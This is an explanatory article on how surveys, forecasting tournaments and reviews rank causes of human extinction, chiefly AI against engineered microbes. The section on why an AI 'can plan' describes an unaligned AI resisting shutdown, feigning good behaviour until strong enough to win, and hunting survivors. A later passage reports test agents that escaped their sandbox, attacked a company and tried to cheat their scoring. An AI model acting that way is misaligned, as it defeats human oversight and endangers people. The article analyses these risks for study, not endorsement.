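# How experts rank the ways humanity could cause its own extinction, and where AI and engineered microbes stand

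## What is being ranked and where the numbers come from

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Since the early 2000s, philosophers, forecasters and natural scientists have used surveys, forecasting tournaments and scholarly reviews to try to judge which human activity is most likely to cause it. Most of these comparisons rank artificial intelligence (AI) above engineered microbes. But the estimated probabilities differ by orders of magnitude between groups, and the order can reverse for disasters that leave most people alive.

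### Extinction and lesser disasters

To cause extinction in the plain sense, a virus would have to kill everyone, including people on remote islands, in mines and at polar research stations. Forecasters usually set the threshold slightly above zero survivors. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran to collect long-range forecasts of threats to humanity, counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

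"Existential catastrophe" is a wider term that covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody could ever overthrow, even though billions of people could be living under it. The phrase is hard to turn into a question with a definite answer, so the researchers on a later Forecasting Research Institute study settled on extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Jhrosenberg, a member of the team, explained in a forum reply that collapse meant either fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million consecutive years.

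In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. A nuclear war followed by a famine that killed two billion people would qualify. *No Place to Hide?* (2026), a paper on how different regions would withstand such disasters, describes the 10% threshold as the usual one, although writers vary in how much time they allow. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay, points out that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people but took decades to do it, so it is unclear whether any recorded event would count.

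With about eight billion people alive, a catastrophe means at least 800 million deaths. Under the tournament's rule, extinction means that more than 99.9999% of the population dies, leaving no more than 5,000 people. A danger can therefore be much more likely to cause a catastrophe than extinction.

Definitions of "existential risk" vary. United States law, as published by govinfo, defines it as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and leaves out the permanent dystopias that philosophers include. Anyone comparing two figures for "existential risk" has to check which definition each author used. Most writers agree on excluding slow attrition. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* describes a literature concerned with one decisive event, several at once, or a single chain of events. On this view, many small, unconnected disasters do not add up to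 an existential catastrophe, however many people they kill.

### The causes on the lists

In these comparisons, a cause is a category under which researchers count deaths. A route is the physical means by which people would die, such as disease or famine. The distinction matters most for AI, because software could kill people only through something else.

Most lists combine several different dangers under "AI". People might misuse AI in war, or rely on it in a crisis and escalate faster than they intended. AI might also speed up research in other fields, especially biology, and so make other dangers worse before anyone had learned to control them. Writers link loss of control most directly to extinction. In this scenario, developers build a system that plans better than people do and pursues goals its developers did not intend. Researchers call this unaligned AI. Such a system might evade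 human supervision that stood in the way of those goals, then reshape the environment to achieve them. People would die because its goals gave it no reason to keep them alive.

"Engineered microbes" are bacteria, viruses and other microbes that people have altered or built. The fear is of runaway organisms, which spread beyond anyone's power to contain them. A dangerous strain could escape from a laboratory by accident, or a state or small group could release one deliberately. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make a weapon of anthrax, though anthrax was a natural agent and the attempt failed. Scientists could also release, or fail to confine, an organism that they wrongly expected to be harmless or to die out. The most discussed example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. A microbe could also kill people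 indirectly, by destroying staple crops and causing famine.

Nuclear war appears on nearly every list. It could kill people worldwide mainly through smoke from burning cities, which could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, though climate modellers disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to do this. The lists usually put climate change and ecological damage under one heading or next to each other. Scholars who study them tend to worry more about famine, conflict and weakened societies than about heat killing everyone directly.

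Nanotechnology, an older entry, refers to manufacturing with atomic precision, which engineers have theorised about but not achieved. The imagined dangers include new weapons and machines that copy themselves without limit. Some lists end with a category for technologies that nobody has yet foreseen. A list drawn up in 1900 would have needed that category to cover nuclear weapons.

Different comparisons group the risks under different headings. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It puts natural and engineered diseases under one heading and has none for nanotechnology. A cause that isn't listed can't be ranked, and splitting or merging headings moves the others up or down.

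### Why natural causes usually come far lower

People have survived the threat of asteroids, volcanic eruptions and exploding stars since long before there was any technology. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used that survival to estimate an upper limit on the rate of human extinction from natural causes.

They assumed that natural causes carry the same small probability of extinction, *μ*, every year. The probability of surviving *t* years is then e^(−*μt*), which shrinks quickly as *μ* or *t* grows, so a long record of survival is evidence against a high *μ*. The genus *Homo*, which includes *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals as well as modern humans, is about two million years old. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 870,000, the genus would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of lasting this long. On this reasoning,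 the natural risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century.

The bound is looser if it has to be nearly certain rather than probable. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used only the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, and ruled out a rate only if it gave humanity no more than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, the bound was about 1 in 14,000 a year. That is about 0.7% over a century, not far below the 1% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 given by the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The near-certain bound alone would therefore not put natural causes at the bottom of everybody's ranking. Geological evidence gives stronger support for placing them there. Asteroids five kilometres or more across hit Earth about once every six million years, and even a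 generous count of mass extinctions gives one about every 30 million years.

Only a species that has survived can study its own survival, so the record might look reassuring however dangerous the past had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias in several ways. In their simplest model, it changed the bounds by less than a factor of two as long as scientifically minded humans had at least some chance of appearing early. The bias became severe only if such people were almost certain to take nearly 200,000 years to appear, which the team considered implausible.

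Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, objects on different grounds that the survival record comes from foragers and is weak evidence about people who depend on power grids and long supply chains. A solar storm that would not have harmed a Stone Age band could now disable electricity across continents. An asteroid too small to threaten the species could hit a nuclear-armed country and be mistaken for an attack. This is a good argument against using the record to dismiss natural disasters in general, but it is weaker for extinction, because a storm that wrecks the grid leaves many people alive to cope with the consequences. And if modern conditions create most of the danger, as with the misread asteroid, classifying the deaths as natural or human-made is partly a matter of convention.

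### Figures that are degrees of belief

*Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases, as an insurer counts fires. For human-made dangers, the survival record is also too short to help. People have lived with nuclear weapons only since 1945. If the calculation that gave 1 in 870,000 for the genus *Homo* used 81 years instead of two million, it would rule out only yearly risks above about 1 in 35, and no serious author proposes a figure that high. The calculation can't be applied to an AI system that plans better than any human, because people have no experience of living with one.

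The percentages in the rankings are therefore degrees of belief. Someone who gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 2% expects it about as strongly as drawing the one black ball from a bag of fifty. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting people to state such beliefs as numbers. People can base these beliefs on evidence, such as how quickly diseases spread or how AI systems behave in tests, but they have to use judgement to turn that evidence into a percentage.

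The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) distinguishes three difficulties in estimating extinction risks. Some events are so rare that there is little evidence about them. Others have no precedent, so expert opinion has to replace data. Others involve several interacting dangers, which makes the overall risk intractable to calculate even when each danger is fairly well understood. AI and engineered microbes clearly lack precedent, and both can also interact with other dangers. The review concludes that scholars must "fumble in the dark with what we have".

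Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested the way weather forecasts can. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred occasions and it rains on about ten of them, we have some reason to trust the forecaster's numbers. Extinction by 2100 is a single event, most of the people forecasting it will not live until then, and if it happens, nobody will be left to check the forecasts.

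### Polls, tournaments and reviews

In a poll, researchers put the same questions to a group of people, usually once, and report the answers. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reported the earliest relevant one, the 2008 Oxford survey, an informal poll of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk. Polls are cheap and can reach thousands of people. But respondents may give each number very little thought, and those who attend a conference on catastrophes or answer a questionnaire about them may be more worried than their colleagues.

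*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which 169 forecasters worked through four stages over four months. They had incentives to make accurate predictions and to write reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Some were experts in fields relevant to the risks, and the others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions. The organisers added dozens of shorter-run questions to the ones about 2100 so that later researchers could check some of the forecasts. Researchers cannot check the extinction forecasts themselves this way, and skill at predicting next year's events may or may not carry over to the end of the century.

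The remaining kind of source is a review, in which one scholar or a team weighs the evidence on each danger. The best-known example is *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. Ord said he meant his figures to show only the right order of magnitude. Readers can follow the reasoning behind each number in a review, which they can seldom do with a poll, but the numbers reflect the judgement of very few people. Some reviewers avoid this problem by declining to give a figure. RAND's team, for example, offered estimates only where it thought them feasible. Reviews and polls are also not fully independent evidence, since reviewers read the polls and people who answer polls may have read the reviews.

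Polls and tournaments produce many answers, and researchers usually report the median, which is the middle answer when all are sorted by size. If five people give 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 60%, the median is 1%. It would still be 1% if the highest answer were 99%, so the median doesn't show how much people disagree.

### What an order can tell when the numbers are poor

Suppose three forecasters each estimate the chance that AI or engineered microbes will end the human species this century. Anna gives AI 10% and microbes 2%, Ben gives 1% and 0.2%, and Carla gives 0.01% and 0.002%. Anna's figures are a thousand times Carla's, so at most one of them can be close to right about how much danger humanity is in. Yet all three rank AI first and think it five times as likely as microbes to be the cause. If they disagree about something general, such as how hard it is to kill everybody by any means,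 that disagreement raises or lowers both of a person's estimates together and leaves their order unchanged. Their agreement could help somebody divide a fixed research budget between the two dangers, but it would be of very little help in deciding how large the budget should be.

Only errors that affect both causes equally are sure to leave the order unchanged. If Anna, Ben and Carla had all read a lot about AI and almost nothing about virology, they might underrate microbes by the same amount, and their agreement would reflect what they had read.

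## Surveys that compare all the causes

Only a few studies have put AI and engineered microbes on the same list. The first was a philosopher's rough ordering in 2002, and the most thorough is still the 2022 tournament.

### Bostrom's list and the 2008 Oxford survey

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) listed sudden disasters that could end intelligent life on Earth, roughly from most to least probable. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war and the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. A badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) came fourth and a genetically engineered biological agent fifth, ahead of natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming.

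Bostrom gave no percentages, and he offered the order as a basis for discussion rather than as a finding. He thought a destructive, self-copying robot the size of a bacterium would be considerably easier to build than a defence against it, and would require no rare materials that inspectors could track. His evidence on microbes was more concrete. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed all the unvaccinated animals and half the vaccinated ones. He did not explain why he ranked superintelligence one place above such a virus, so the gap between them means little.

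The 2008 Oxford survey attached numbers to a similar list. In July that year, people attending the Oxford conference gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these medians:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
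| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

Some of these headings overlap. "All wars" includes nuclear wars, for example, so adding up the column would count some deaths twice. The headings also differ in what they count. Respondents estimated the total killed by AI but only the number killed in the single biggest engineered pandemic. This doesn't affect the extinction estimates, because extinction can happen only once, but at the million-death level it slightly lowers the estimate for pandemics relative to the one for AI.

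Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a blank to mean zero probability. If so, the medians are too high, especially for the causes that most people dismissed. The researchers also expected several biases to affect the answers, including unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger a higher total probability when it is split into named parts, and the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. They plotted the individual answers as dots but didn't state how many people had responded.

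Nanotechnology ranked first in 2002 and tied for first with AI in 2008, but the 2022 tournament did not include it among its causes of extinction. The earlier respondents could still be right, because their forecasts run to 2100. But nanotechnology's decline shows that a cause can top these lists because of arguments about a technology that nobody has built, then lose its place without any disaster or discovery to settle the matter. AI's rank in 2008 also rested on arguments about a technology that nobody had built.

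### Pamlin and Armstrong's estimates of 2015

Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) wrote *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation. They searched the academic literature and the priorities of leading organisations for dangers with a potentially "infinite impact", and discussed the selection at two expert workshops. They used "infinite impact" to mean either the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering with no recovery, which is closer to existential catastrophe than to extinction.

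For most of the twelve risks, they gave two probabilities over the next hundred years: the chance of an infinite impact, and the chance of reaching a threshold at which a disaster could set off a chain of events leading to one. They gave synthetic biology, their heading for engineered microbes, a 0.01% chance of an infinite impact and a 1% chance of reaching the threshold. These figures imply that only about one in a hundred disasters that reached the threshold would go on to have an infinite impact. For AI, they gave a range of 0–10% for both probabilities.

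Pamlin and Armstrong used the same range for both outcomes because they thought an extremely intelligent AI would be more likely to cause extinction than a lesser disaster. They made the usual argument about unaligned AI and added that such a system would probably try to acquire as many resources as possible, whatever its original goals.

AI cannot strictly be ranked above any other risk, because its range starts at zero. The midpoint of 5% would be 500 times the figure for synthetic biology, but the lower end would put AI last. Pamlin and Armstrong called all their numbers placeholders and described them as an attempt to assemble existing estimates, which they hoped others would improve.

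Pamlin and Armstrong's assessment was not independent of the earlier lists. Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed and which had published the 2008 survey. The institute hosted one of the two workshops, and Pamlin and Armstrong thanked Sandberg, among others, for his help. Because of these ties, AI's consistent ranking above engineered microbes from 2002 to 2015 is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

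### How the 2022 tournament worked

The 2022 tournament (XPT) brought in many people from outside that circle. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams's account of the findings on disease. Hadshar's companion account of the AI results reverses the two numbers, but Williams must be right, because Hadshar's own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

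The superforecasters had earned that label in research published in 2015 or done exceptionally well in later tournaments run by the forecasting company Good Judgment. The organisers recruited experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. They also posted a call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement worry about human extinction. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage of the full report that readers quoted in the discussion of Hadshar's post. The experts are therefore not a representative sample of their professions.

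Forecasters first wrote down their own probabilities and reasons. The organisers then grouped them into teams, which discussed the questions and summarised the best arguments for the team's median forecast and for higher and lower ones. Forecasters could revise their own probabilities throughout, and the main published medians come from the final stage. Forecasting stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

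The organisers used reciprocal scoring to reward accuracy on questions about years after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. The organisers hoped that skill at predicting others' views would be an early sign of reliable long-range judgement, but nobody yet knows whether it is.

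The participants who scored best gave lower estimates of the risk from AI than their groups as a whole. The median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people), against 0.38% among all superforecasters. It was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people), against 3% among all AI experts. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that they may know one another's opinions from years of talking about forecasts.

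### What the forecasters answered

The superforecasters' medians were as follows. "Other natural causes" excludes disease. The organisers asked about pathogens (microbes that cause disease) only for 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
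| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | – | – | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | – | – | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

AI's rank depends on the end date of the forecast. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause human extinction by 2030, and they ranked even natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes above AI. For extinction by 2050, they thought AI was three times as likely a cause as nuclear war, and by 2100 about five times. They expected the danger from AI to arrive later, so someone who expects powerful AI sooner would rank it higher at earlier dates.

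In a follow-up survey, 78 superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction by AI before 2100. When they were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070, their median rose to 1% for 2100 and 3% for 2200. Under the same assumption, the AI experts' estimate for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%. Doubts about whether AGI would arrive in time explain much of the superforecasters' low figure, but evidently not all of it.

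The five causes in the table add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% the superforecasters gave to extinction from any cause. Medians needn't add up, because a different person can be the median forecaster on each question. Some forecasters may also have considered dangers outside the table. The call for volunteers named climate as one of the tournament's four themes, but Williams lists only AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks as the human-made dangers the tournament compared.

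Experts gave higher figures for nearly everything. The median domain expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. For AI, the specialists' medians were 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. For engineered pathogens, biology specialists gave 3% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction. Nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction by nuclear war at 0.55%, a figure quoted in a reader's comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

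Williams reports that every group in the tournament, including domain experts, considered biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause either a catastrophe or extinction. This clearly holds for superforecasters, but the domain experts' median estimate for extinction was higher for engineered pathogens (1%) than for nuclear war (0.55%). The domain experts' three figures are also harder to interpret because each comes from a different set of people judging the danger they work on, so ranking the dangers by these figures partly reflects which profession worries most about its own subject.

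According to the organisers' announcement, superforecasters and experts disagreed most about AI. That is true in percentage points, but their estimates of the risk of extinction differed by a factor of about eight for AI and a hundred for engineered pathogens. People who gave a high figure for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others, so part of the gap between the groups is a general disagreement about risk that doesn't change how the dangers rank. That general disagreement can't explain why the gap is wider for pathogens. As a result of the wider gap, the superforecasters rated extinction by AI 38 times as likely as extinction by engineered pathogens, while the experts rated it only 3 times as likely.

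Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument had not materially changed either side's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, especially on questions too far in the future for them to be shown wrong. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were.

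The organisers also asked participants how they would spend money and researchers' time. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of a hundred new researchers. But when asked to divide $50 billion as if nobody were already spending anything on these dangers, the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second by the end of the tournament. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the margin, even if nuclear war deserved more in total. Forecasters can therefore favour AI for extra funding while ranking it below nuclear war as a cause of catastrophe.

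### The separate questions about pathogens

The tournament's funders worried about information hazards, which are true information that could help somebody do harm. Teams competing to write the most convincing account of how a microbe could kill everyone might have produced something useful to a terrorist. The organisers therefore kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament. They asked them in surveys at the beginning and end, and requested numbers without written reasons.

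This makes the pathogen figures weaker than those for AI and nuclear war. Nobody had to defend them or hear a counterargument. They also came from fewer people. All 89 superforecasters and 14 biological experts completed the opening survey, but only 73 superforecasters (77 in one of Williams's tables) and seven biological experts completed the closing one, which supplied the published medians. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest, so it could shift to a neighbouring answer if one person changed their mind.

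Eight of the 14 were graduate students, four worked on policy, two were doctors and one was a professor, with some in more than one role. The organisers said on the forum, when asked about the experts' backgrounds, that they expected this group to be more concerned about catastrophe than, for instance, people attending a conference on global health security. Williams warns against treating the 14 as representative of their field.

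Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by engineered pathogens fell roughly tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. Dropouts did not cause this, as the same pattern appears among people who answered both surveys. The tournament never opened this question for discussion, yet within a few months the superforecasters' median changed by more than the fivefold gap between AI and nuclear war in their final answers.

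The main tournament did include less sensitive questions about disease, and the answers are hard to reconcile with the extinction figures. The biological experts expected 3.4 attacks by 2050 with biological weapons that would each kill more than 1,000 people. Their median for attacks that would kill more than 100,000 was zero, whether by states or by other groups. Yet several of the same people later put the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens by 2100, with at least 800 million deaths, at around 3%.

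These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since the disaster could happen after 2050 or result from a laboratory accident. Williams offers two other explanations. Forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular paths to disaster. Or the experts may have been thinking of something the detailed questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on purpose. If so, some of their 1% for engineered pathogens also reflects worry about AI.

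### Surveys since 2022

No later survey on the same scale appears to have compared AI and engineered microbes. The 2025 paper by Karger and colleagues analyses the 2022 forecasts, and the review *Extinction of the human species*, also from 2025, gathers existing expert judgements but includes no new poll. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined the shorter-run questions and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025.

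Other recent work compares dangers within a single field. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged 24 risks from AI and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or harm on the same scale to something intangible such as democracy or privacy, so those percentages can't be compared with the tournament's 2.13%. The list also has no separate entry for nuclear war or pandemics, so it doesn't show how AI ranks against them.

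The best comparison of AI with engineered microbes is therefore four years old. The superforecasters thought AI less dangerous than an asteroid until 2030, and the experts disagreed, but both groups made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released.

### How the order changes with the death toll

Respondents to the 2008 survey thought an engineered pandemic was more likely than AI to kill a million people (median estimates of 30% and 10%) or a billion people (10% and 5%). They thought AI was more likely to cause extinction, where its median estimate stayed at 5% and the pandemic's fell to 2%.

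The 2022 superforecasters thought nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). They ranked engineered pathogens below AI for both outcomes. Their forecasts came from a large and careful exercise, whereas the evidence that microbes can overtake AI comes from an informal conference poll.

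Engineered microbes might still be more likely than AI to cause smaller disasters. The superforecasters put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 4%, and the experts put it at just over 10%. Hadshar's figures for AI only cover disasters that kill at least 10% of humanity, so they can't show which danger is more likely to kill 1%.

Dividing each median for extinction by the median for the lesser disaster gives a rough idea of how often people expected such a disaster to kill everyone. The lesser disaster for 2008 is a billion deaths, about 15% of the people then alive, and for 2022 it is the tournament's catastrophe.

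| Cause | 2008 survey | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5 ÷ 5 = 100% | 0.38 ÷ 2.13 = 18% |
| Engineered pandemic or pathogens | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% | 0.01 ÷ 0.8 = 1.3% |
| Nuclear war | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% | 0.074 ÷ 4 = 1.9% |
| Natural pandemic or pathogens | 0.05 ÷ 5 = 1% | 0.0018 ÷ 1 = 0.2% |

AI has by far the highest ratio in both columns, which produces the reversals. The superforecasters thought AI was about half as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, but that an AI catastrophe was nearly ten times as likely to leave almost nobody alive. This made AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They also thought natural pathogens were slightly more likely than engineered ones to cause a catastrophe, but that engineered pathogens were more than five times as likely to cause extinction.

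These ratios are only a rough guide, because the median answers on catastrophe and extinction may come from different people. Suppose three forecasters put the probability of catastrophe at 10%, 2% and 1%, and of extinction at 5%, 0.002% and 0.2%, respectively. The medians are 2% and 0.2%, so the ratio is 10%. But the forecasters' own ratios are 50%, 0.1% and 20%, so none of them thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance of ending in extinction. To find the typical forecaster's view, a researcher would have to calculate each person's ratio and take the median.

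A smaller problem is that the tournament's definition of catastrophe had a five-year limit, while its definition of extinction had no time limit. If something left everyone sterile, the population could slowly fall below 5,000 without ever meeting the definition of catastrophe. Forecasters who took slow extinction seriously would raise the ratio even if they didn't believe sudden disasters were any deadlier.

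For AI, the AI experts' medians imply a ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk of 25%, fairly close to the superforecasters' 18%. For engineered pathogens, the biological experts' medians of 3% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction imply a ratio of 33%, which is about 27 times the superforecasters' ratio and higher than the AI experts' ratio for AI. By these estimates, AI ranks higher as an extinction risk because it is more likely to cause a catastrophe, not because that catastrophe would be more likely to end in extinction. But the 33% comes from seven people who gave no reasons for their answers.

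## The case for ranking AI first

Many people who rank AI first argue that a hostile AI could keep killing until no one was left, whereas a microbe or a war would probably leave survivors. The best-known estimates supporting their view come from *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord. Another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, estimated the risk by breaking it into steps and multiplying their probabilities.

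### Ord's table

In 2020, Ord estimated the chance that each cause would bring about an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
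| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any cause | 1 in 6 |

AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total. His estimate started from what he took to be the usual view among AI researchers, that machines had about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. In a podcast interview that year, he put the chance that humanity would then lose control of its future at about one in five, which makes the overall risk about one in ten. He defended the one in five by pointing out that people dominate other animals through intelligence, and that researchers trying to give AI systems human values had found the work very hard.

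The table ranks causes of existential catastrophe, which can leave people alive, so it is not quite a ranking of causes of extinction. AI would still come first for extinction unless an existential catastrophe from AI were less than a third as likely to kill everyone as one from an engineered pandemic.

Ord warned that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. That margin could reverse the order of the top two risks, with AI as low as 1 in 30 and engineered pandemics as high as 1 in 10. Nuclear war would still be far below both, so Ord's table is much stronger evidence that AI and engineered microbes are the two leading dangers than that AI is the greater of the two.

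He returned to the subject in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, but didn't issue a new table. He thought the danger from climate change had fallen and the danger from nuclear war had risen. He thought the danger from AI had changed in both directions. The newest systems learned from human writing and so picked up something of human values, but companies were racing to build them.

### A microbe can't plan

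Suppose someone releases a virus that kills nine in ten of the people it infects and spreads as easily as measles. For the first few weeks, there would be new hosts everywhere. Then, as people died or hid, each infected person would meet fewer others, and islands would close their ports. The virus would mutate, but natural selection favours variants that spread well, and reaching the last uninfected village would barely help a variant spread, so nothing in this process would direct the virus towards the people still alive.

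Unlike a virus, an unaligned AI whose goals conflict with human survival would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it couldn't achieve its goals while switched off. It would also have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win, so its developers might see no warning. Before acting, it would need a supply of electricity, chips and repairs that didn't depend on the people it was about to harm. It might get these from robots, or from people it had paid, deceived or threatened.

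Once the conflict was open, the system could watch how people defended themselves and change its methods. If some escaped to islands or bunkers, it could search for them. If it won, it could stay in control, and the survivors would never get the decades of peace they would need to rebuild.

Distance and isolation protect people from a microbe because it can't plan a way around them, but they would only delay an AI that could. This is a good reason to expect, as the 2022 superforecasters did, that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction more often than a pandemic would, though it is no reason to think anyone will build such an AI.

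The argument also depends on the AI having a motive to kill the last survivors, who might be no threat to a system that already controlled everything else. The usual answer is that it would eventually take the land, water or sunlight that people needed, which is plausible only for some goals. The comparison with microbes is also a little unfair, because it pits an AI that plans against a microbe that nobody is directing. A hostile state or cult could plan too, and could release one strain after another.

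Until recently, nobody had seen AI systems do anything like this outside small experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

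The attack is evidence for the argument's claim about method, because large numbers of agents coordinated and found a way to their goal that nobody had intended. It is much weaker evidence about motive, since cheating on a test doesn't require anyone's death, and weaker still about whether such agents could defeat people determined to stop them.

### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power their makers never meant them to have. He split the danger into six steps and gave each a conditional probability, the chance that it happens if all the earlier steps have. Multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance of the whole sequence. The two right-hand columns below show the results when the probability of every step except the last is ten percentage points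 lower or higher than Carlsmith's.

| Step | Carlsmith | Less worried | More worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
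| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| The loss of power amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Whole sequence** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12%** |

Carlsmith's running product falls from 65% to 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and finally 5.1%. Ten points is a small disagreement about questions this hard, yet the worried reader's result of 12% is more than six times the relaxed reader's 1.8%. Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics falls between the two, although it covers a longer period.

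By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to more than 10%. Modest increases in the individual probabilities could produce a change of that size. Raising each of the first five by about 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%, is enough to double the product.

The chance that people can build such systems looks higher now than it did in 2021. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best AI systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they managed only tasks that took seconds. It also notes that GPT-6, one of OpenAI's latest models, still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. But certainty that people will be able to build Carlsmith's systems, with the other estimates unchanged, would raise the product only from 5.1% to 7.9%. Certainty about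 the incentives as well would raise it to 9.9%. The rest of the disagreement is about whether people can make the systems safe and whether they can stop those that turn out to be unsafe.

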